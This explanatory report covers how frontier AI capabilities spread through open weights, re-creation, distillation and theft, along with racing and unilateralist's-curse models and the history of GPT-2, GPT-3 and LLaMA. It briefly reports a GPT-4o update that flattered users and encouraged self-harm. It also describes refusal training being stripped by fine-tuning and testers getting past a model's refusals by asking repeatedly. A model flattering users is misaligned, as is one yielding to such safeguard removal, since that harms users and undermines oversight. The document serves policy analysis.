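# The spread of frontier AI capabilities beyond the leading firms

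## How AI capabilities spread, and why this is a separate problem from honest research

In AI policy, proliferation means the spread of a capability from the developer that first reached it to more developers and users. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. A company that reaches a new level of capability first is a leading developer, and one that reaches it after a leading developer has shown it can be done is a follower. Neither term implies anything about how careful the company is.

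Most of this spread is harmless, and a good deal of it is useful. The worry is about a few capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human help. Some of the people or groups who acquire these capabilities may take fewer precautions than the company that had them first.

### Weights, services and downloads

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. In training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with those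 files and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

Making those files is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars for data, specialist staff and compute, the computing work that goes into training and running models. Running a finished model costs far less. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that many more people therefore have the means to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

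Most users never handle a model's weight files. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls. A user types a request into an app, or another program sends one through an API (a channel for software rather than people), and only the answer is sent back. The developer can see both the request and the answer. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own computers, and the developer doesn't see the requests or the answers.

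Some companies offer partial access by letting customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on extra examples, without releasing the weights. A few developers release the weights and also publish their training data and code. Strictly, only these last models are "open source", though newspapers and companies use the term for almost any downloadable model. The distinction hardly matters for the spread of a capability, because the weights alone are enough to spread it.

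### Which safeguards survive a download

A developer can build safeguards against harmful use around a model or into the model itself. Safeguards around the model include filtering requests and answers, checking who customers are, watching for suspicious patterns, banning accounts, and fixing or withdrawing the model if something goes wrong. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, or remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

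Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer enforce the safeguards that run outside the model. It may include a filter with the download, but users can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Taking down the download page does slow the spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but existing copies keep working.

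Refusal training changes a model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights gets it too, but it is easy to undo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples was enough to undo it, and notes that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. In tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

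The largest models take serious hardware and skill to serve and retrain, but that offers less protection against this than it might seem. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy, and after that ordinary users only have to download it.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the best protection against malicious retraining, because an attacker can switch off a refusal but has to teach missing knowledge from scratch. In work by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering resisted such retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a request. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, had little effect. They also doubt how well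 the method will work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Closed models are still not secure. People find prompts that get past their refusals, and researchers have removed the refusals using companies' own fine-tuning services. But a developer can notice these attacks on a closed model and respond, which it cannot do with a model that people have downloaded.

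### Four routes

A capability can reach a new developer through published weights, independent re-creation, distillation or theft. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses a narrower definition that counts only free access, leaks and theft. This leaves out independent re-creation, which is probably the hardest route to block.

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to spread its capabilities. In February 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia released StyleGAN, a model that generates photographs of people who do not exist. By the end of that year, fake social media accounts were using faces it had generated.

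In independent re-creation, the follower trains its own model using published methods, public data and the knowledge that the result is possible. Google's DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020. Two years later, a separate group of researchers released OpenFold, which was similarly capable, used much less training data and ran faster. This example and the StyleGAN one come from Anderljung and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that others usually reproduced or beat a new result within one to two years. By 2026, testers were measuring the lag in months.

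Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

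Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and a developer using it still needs compute and a decent starting model. It is legal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use to build competing products. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. The White House science office complained of "industrial-scale campaigns" in an April 2026 memorandum quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

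A thief can steal a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025, but weights have leaked. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A thief can also steal know-how, some of which can be passed on through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that US prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, allegedly to capture confidential talk about the company's technology.

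How a capability spreads affects which safeguards come with it. Published or stolen weights keep the original model's refusal training until somebody removes it, while a follower that re-creates the capability has only the safeguards it chooses to add. Better security for the weights can prevent theft, but it can't stop a rival with its own data centre from re-creating the capability, so a leading developer can prevent some of the spread at best.

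### What spread is good for

There is also a strong case against keeping every model closed. Hospitals and firms can run an open-weight model on their own premises without sending private data to anyone. Speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can adapt one, as can researchers and small businesses that could not afford to train their own. The supplier cannot change or discontinue the model they are using. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

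Wider access to capable models also has some safety benefits. Some research into how models work internally requires their weights, and outsiders who have the weights can check a developer's claims. Defenders can run a model on their own systems to find security holes before attackers do. There would also be dangers if only two or three companies held all the capable AI.

How far these benefits justify release depends on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. The report limits this claim to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and adds that the answer depends on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept. The question is still open for the dangerous capabilities.

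### Two questions that come apart

Anderljung and colleagues distinguished the "Proliferation Problem" from two others: developers may fail to detect a model's dangerous capabilities, and it is hard to keep a model in use from causing harm. The distinction matters because public argument about AI companies tends to centre on whether leading developers study their models' dangers honestly and report what they find. That is worth asking, but it doesn't cover what happens when a developer with fewer precautions reaches the same capability.

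Suppose a company called Alder finishes a model and carefully tests whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Outside evaluators repeat the tests and confirm that the model can break into a mid-sized corporate network on its own. Alder publishes the result in full, guards the weights well, sells access only to customers whose identity it has checked, and monitors what they do. Eight months later a follower, Birch, trains a model that can do the same thing. The company doesn't know this because it never tested for it. Birch publishes the weights, and within days somebody has removed the refusal training and posted the altered copy.

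Alder reports its research with complete honesty, but the attacks still happen. Better reporting by Alder would not change what Birch does. Alder's report does give network owners eight months' warning, which the UK AI Security Institute calls preparation time, but this helps only if the owners use it.

In another case, Alder has the same model but Birch does not exist. No other developer is within five years of matching the model, its weights are secure, and nobody is distilling it. Alder's testers find that the model can break into networks, and a manager cuts the finding from the report to the regulator. Because there is officially no danger, the company lets its staff use the model without monitoring, and an employee with a grudge uses it to attack a hospital. Chip controls, limits on open weights and a ban on distillation would not have prevented the attack, because the capability never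 spread to another developer. Outside testing or protection for whistleblowers might have brought the hidden finding to light.

Policy researchers already treat the two problems separately. IAPS, the think tank that published *Scaling Securely*, has one report on how companies should report the risks of models they use internally, under rules in California, New York and the EU, and a separate memo on distillation. The remedies can also conflict. Publishing Alder's weights would let outsiders catch the false report, but it would also give everyone the capability.

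Answering one of these questions does not answer the other, but they do affect each other. If a leading developer misses or hides a dangerous capability, nobody knows there is anything to contain until it has spread. A competitor close behind may also tempt the leader to cut its testing short, a pressure theorists have modelled since 2013.

### What makes a developer less careful

Birch is the less careful company in the story because of what it did, and an outsider could have checked all of it. Four practices matter most:

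- Testing before release. Does the developer look for dangerous capabilities, and for an open-weight model, does it also test a copy that it has deliberately tried to corrupt?
- Published results. Can outsiders see what the tests found, preferably with independent testers involved?
- Safeguards. Do they work in the form in which people will actually get the model?
- Security of weights. How hard would it be to steal the ones the developer means to keep? Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in work for RAND, set out five security levels that can serve as a yardstick.

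A developer is less careful than another if it does less of this for a model of similar capability. The models have to be similar because a weak model doesn't need to be tested for whether it could help someone make bioweapons. A company can also be more careful than another about testing but less careful about security.

A developer's size, country and openness are poor guides to how carefully it releases its models. Z.AI is Chinese and publishes weights. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI staff co-wrote that account, so the company is describing its own conduct. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of the model for harmful uses and reported that they stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

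Open-weight releases need more care than closed ones. A developer that misjudges a danger in a closed model can add a filter after release, but an open-weight developer has to judge the danger correctly beforehand. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower threshold for calling a capability dangerous when the weights will be public.

Under this definition, a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will look less careful than it is. This weakness seems tolerable, because network owners and health authorities cannot prepare for a danger using results they never see.

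## 2013 to 2018: why the least careful developer may set the risk

The theory came well before the evidence. In 2013, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote two papers that still shape the argument. One describes developers who cut corners to beat each other, and the other describes how developers who want only the common good can still cause harm because one of them misjudges what is safe.

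### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.

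The outcome then depends on the winner's safety level. At 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning. It also raises the risk of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. Adding teams therefore reduces the extra risk each team creates by lowering its safety level, while the gain in its chance of winning stays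 the same. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 2. At that value, the best possible team's lead over the worst is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
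|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less hostility lowers the risk because a team that can live with a rival's victory has less reason to gamble to prevent it. More knowledge can raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble rather than accept a likely loss. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. The runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, and this stops being worthwhile only when the leader's safety level is no higher than its lead divided by e, the level of hostility. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival (e = 1) therefore settles on a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

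Extra teams increase the risk here too, because they narrow the typical gap between the top two. The one exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. More teams can then reduce the risk, because the winner is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In the model, when teams know only their own skill, the stronger ones choose more safety, so the winner is at least as careful as any other team. The danger comes from the pressure that rivals put on it. The race also ends with the first AI, so a follower that gets there eight months later adds no risk. The model can explain why a leading developer might cut its testing short, but it doesn't cover Birch, the careless follower in the earlier example.

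### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a case without rivalry. Several people or organisations can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want the best for everyone, but each decides alone, and each judgement contains some random error. If the step is harmful, most of them will hold back, but the harm still happens if just one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead.

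"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did. He imported a dozen or two from England and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most reviled pest.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that any one actor wrongly decides to go ahead. The chance that this actor holds back is 1 − p. If N actors decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

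1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of taking the harmful step, the chance that at least one does is about 23% with five actors and about 64% with 20, even though the actors in the larger group are just as careful.

Developers differ in how careful they are, and the least careful one matters most. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model and a fifth has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 59%. Reducing the four careful developers' chances to zero would lower this only to 50%, while making the fifth as careful as the others would lower it to 23%. This calculation applies particularly well to publishing model weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

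Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. The simplest of the several methods they suggest is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if the information is itself dangerous, and people may still disagree after they have heard everything.

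Another way is for each actor to correct its own judgement. An actor that favours a step everyone else has declined should suspect that its estimate is the most optimistic in the group, and too high. In a worked case with typical errors of size 1, the best rule for two actors is to proceed only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54. For four actors the threshold is 1. The paper notes that few people reason this precisely, so it also suggests deferring to a law, a majority vote or a guess at how such a vote would go, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Biologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

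Deferring to the law works less well across borders. If each country sets its own rules, the country with the most optimistic view of a technology is the most likely to permit it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too.

The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), raises the obvious objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and officials with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. A reply on an online forum, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, mostly defends unilateral action. In the paper, Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be easier to remember, and that the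 bias toward acting can be real even if other forces have made people too timid.

Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people treat the curse as a flaw in every group. That seems right, and it already follows from the correction for optimism described above. The formula applies to actors who take their own estimates at face value. The theory cannot settle whether AI developers do this, because that is a question about their conduct.

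### Developers who watch each other

The 23% and 64% figures also assume that developers decide independently. AI developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all 20 developers rely on the same test, which wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them releases the model is then 5% rather than 64%. But when the test is wrong, all 20 would release the model, and a majority vote would approve the release.

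Partly shared errors fall between independent and fully shared ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of AI advisers, each of which is right 70% of the time. With 14 independent advisers, the chance that all are wrong is about 5 in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5 in their underlying errors, it is about 1.5 in 100. The same mathematics applies to developers, so shared errors weaken the voting remedy but also make the lone optimist less of a problem.

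Developers also react to their position in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies over at least five rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The game had simple rules and smaller stakes than a real company faces. If the result carries over, being behind is enough to make a follower's p higher than a leader's.

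A laggard will not always gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, the weaker side uses a risky technology before catching up only if hostility is strong and the weaker side is itself fairly capable.

Learning from accidents should reduce the risk over time. If one developer's release causes visible harm, the others can revise their estimates before making the same mistake. But the formula gives the chance of a first harmful release, and developers can learn from that release only after it happens. This learning is much more useful if the first accident is small than if it is a pandemic, when it would help very little. Developers can also learn the wrong lesson from a risky release that happens to go well.

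Later work has qualified the 2013 result that knowledge makes races more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals can increase or reduce the danger. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that secrecy makes restraint harder. Their two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once. A firm that can watch its rival can respond when the rival starts to pull ahead. If new capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm can build a big lead before anyone reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms deciding when to stop. When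 the risk is high, they would stop if their rivals did, but poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition. Because AI companies keep adjusting to one another, the later models seem the better guide to the effects of secrecy.

### When caution pays

In the racing model, precautions can only set a team back. That is too pessimistic if customers prefer products that work reliably. Armstrong and colleagues leave this preference out, but it is easy to add. Suppose it makes up half the ground a team loses by taking precautions. The equilibrium safety level then doubles, up to the maximum of 1. With five fully hostile teams, µ at 2 and no team knowing its own or any other team's skill, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

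*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that competition need not reduce safety, and lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. But buyers pay for safety that protects them. A company will pay more for a model that doesn't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, since the victims would be other people. Unless the law makes developers liable, market demand is therefore weakest for the precautions that matter most for limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

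Who suffers when something goes wrong also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe teams spend resources on precautions and move more slowly, while an unsafe team risks a disaster that wipes out its own gains. That risk gives developers a selfish reason to be careful. Some AI failures, such as a product that breaks in public, do hurt the developer, but a cyberattack by somebody who downloaded the weights mostly hurts other people.

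Selfish firms can have reason not to race if a disaster that would hit everyone is likely enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and both firms risk losing all future profits whenever the most capable AI is ahead of that research. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

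These results correct the 2013 picture, but they hold only if players see the danger and expect it to affect them. A developer that never tests for a capability has no such reason to stop.

### Why more developers make agreement harder

Two papers from 2026 revisit how the number of competitors affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result when each company keeps its own resources. Each company gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and that share shrinks as more companies join. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.

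Those percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the inputs to produce 75% with three companies. The rise in risk is more robust than the numbers. If each new company brings its own fixed danger, total risk rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five, even though companies may respond to extra rivals by putting less into research.

Gan also has a result that favours openness. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real releases are late and incomplete, and Gan points out that they also reach foreign rivals. The model covers only the danger that companies lose control of their own AI. It omits misuse of what they publish, which is the main objection to publishing dangerous capabilities.

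One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every company. In Gan's three-company example, when one company slows to the pace all three would jointly choose, the other two slow only part of the way. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow to that pace.

An agreement that requires everyone to comply faces the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because any member can make it fail. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of breaking a promise to pause. The chance that all keep it is about 86% with three developers and 36% with 20. Monitoring and penalties can improve those odds, but each new developer is another to find, persuade and watch.

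Two papers from 2025 describe this as a problem of proliferation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the spread of AI systems which can help with AI research is dangerous even if the systems are not directly useful for harm, because it increases the number of developers who can work at the frontier and so makes a coordinated pause harder. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a global halt, but their argument about the number of developers doesn't depend on how likely they think extinction is. Nor does it assume malice, since a well-meaning developer that thinks a pause is unnecessary can break it as effectively as a hostile one.

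Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, cite the 2013 racing paper for the more modest claim that slowing proliferation allows more time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination gets harder. They accept that proliferation has benefits and are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. They still favour caution once models can rapidly improve themselves to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, until society has been shown to be resilient to such attacks.

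## 2019 to 2024: models held back, reproduced, leaked and released

The first well-known attempt to hold back a language model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model's weights, the training code and the data because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper.

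GPT-2 was erratic. About half of its attempts were reasonable on topics that came up often in its training data, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability to itself for long, and knew that some researchers could already reproduce the model. By holding the model back, it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right.

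In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to a "staged release". It would publish larger versions over several months and look for signs of harm between releases. Selected research partners got the larger versions early. The table gives each version's size in parameters, another word here for weights.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | OpenAI's position at the time |
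|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model is too risky to publish |
| May | 355 million | Many others can already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Other developers took a similar approach at first, including Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet published a full-size model, even though several groups had one.

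### Two master's students and $50,000

Before OpenAI reached its last stage, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released *OpenGPT-2*, their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of the model. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted code from Grover, the Allen Institute team's model, and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, which specified web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. They asked OpenAI's researchers to clarify some details, without success. Their copy still predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard datasets.

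The students put the cost at about $50,000 of rented computing, which Google supplied. By 2024, retraining the smallest GPT-2 cost about $20, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). The dataset stayed in use longer than the model, with close to 500,000 downloads a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

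Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if the model was hard to copy, and that two beginners had just shown it wasn't. They also thought that people trying to detect machine-written text needed large models. Both points have some force, but private copies in laboratories don't give the public access, and several groups that could have published had chosen not to. This is close to the situation in "The Unilateralist's Curse", since five or more groups held back until one more group saw the matter differently and published. The students' reason was a little different from the one in that paper, though. Besides judging the harm to be small, they thought that holding back would achieve nothing because somebody else would publish, and anyone who acts on that belief makes it true.

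OpenAI released the full model in November. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no strong evidence that anyone was doing it. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version OpenAI had published in August. However, a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone.

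The feared surge of fake text did not happen, which made OpenAI more willing to publish. Its absence is weak evidence about the full model, however, because the public had been able to download a full-size model, the students' version, for a few months at most. OpenAI did not cite the students' copy as a reason for its decision, though it accepted that motivated people could replicate a language model without its help.

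### How long GPT-3 stayed ahead

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was a better test of holding a model back. This time the company published no version, not even a small one, and let customers use the model only through an API. Ben Cottier traced what followed in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The study draws on about 500 hours of research and on interviews or correspondence with about 30 experts.

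Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning that they were similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose, at least as capable, and trained with at least 10²³ (a hundred billion trillion) operations of compute. The other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. His test for a replication was stricter, requiring a model with the same architecture, trained from scratch, that scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests).

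Google's DeepMind had trained the first better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021. Cottier estimates that nine months of that wait were avoidable and resulted partly from a wish to delay wide access to a powerful model. Anyone judging by published papers in early 2021 would have thought that OpenAI had no equal. The lag visible to outsiders may therefore be much longer than the real one.

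The first successful copy of GPT-3 that outsiders could obtain was OPT-175B, which Meta offered to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 appeared. It only just passed Cottier's test, scoring about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks. Cottier called the 2% limit somewhat arbitrary and later wrote that he would probably no longer class OPT-175B as a successful replication. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3 appeared, he was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was indisputably better than GPT-3.

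Money explains most of the delay. The table shows Cottier's estimates, with the range he was 90% confident in.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

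Data and salaries were minor costs compared with compute. He estimated that total compute for a typical project cost 16 times as much as labour. But skilled people were still the second-biggest obstacle, because they are scarce at any salary and a weaker team wastes more compute. He thought that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes, and four people with a combined two years' experience might manage it.

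Google and DeepMind already had the money, engineers and data, but it took GPT-3 to convince them that making a language model much larger would make it so much more useful. Cottier guessed that without the relevant OpenAI papers, nobody else would have built a model as capable or discovered the regularities in scaling behind it for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Keeping the weights secret did little to slow these rivals, because for them the sensitive information was the result itself.

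Smaller developers needed other kinds of help, mainly donated compute and free software for training large models. The research collective EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but only managed a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. By Cottier's estimate, it lost about two months because no suitable code was public and another four weeks over data, but saved a month by copying the training settings that OpenAI had published. Meta lost only about two weeks because of the missing code. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a GPT-3-like model on its own in those two years, but he thought that hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model themselves once they had the weights.

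To explain why withholding GPT-3 worked so much better than withholding GPT-2, Cottier points out that GPT-3 needed roughly a hundred times as much compute and that OpenAI hadn't released smaller versions of it. Image generators support the point about compute. Small developers quickly produced models that matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2. One of them, Stable Diffusion, used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute on chips about six times as efficient, so by rough arithmetic it cost about 1/36 as much to train.

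These findings rest on a few similar models and on estimates that often span a factor of ten. Cottier was least confident about what they implied for the future, but he expected, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers would publish less. He recommended that anyone trying to limit the spread focus on compute. He left out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have mattered for language models so far.

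### The LLaMA leak

The weights of the image model Stable Diffusion had already leaked by then. Stability AI planned to offer the model through a hosted service for a while before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak only made the weights public earlier than planned.

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied, much as it had done with OPT-175B, so that they could study problems such as bias and false statements. The plan depended on every approved researcher keeping the model files private, but within a week the files were on public file-sharing networks.

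In a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak of the company's LLaMA model regrettable but predictable. They wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of what would happen if the model got out, and complained that it had few safeguards. Unlike ChatGPT, LLaMA would write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money. The senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. Even so, experts quoted by VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

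The letter documents little harm from LLaMA. Its examples include people using the model to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Its stronger argument is that Meta had lost control of the copies in circulation.

### A chatbot for $600

A few weeks after LLaMA came out, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, showed that such a model could be turned into a chatbot quickly and cheaply. The team started with the smallest LLaMA, which has seven billion parameters. Like most models that have had only their main training, it was good at continuing text but not at following instructions. The team used 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples for an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which produced 52,000 more for less than $500. Training LLaMA on these took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

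Five of the student authors then compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The result surprised them because Alpaca was so small and they had trained it on a modest number of examples.

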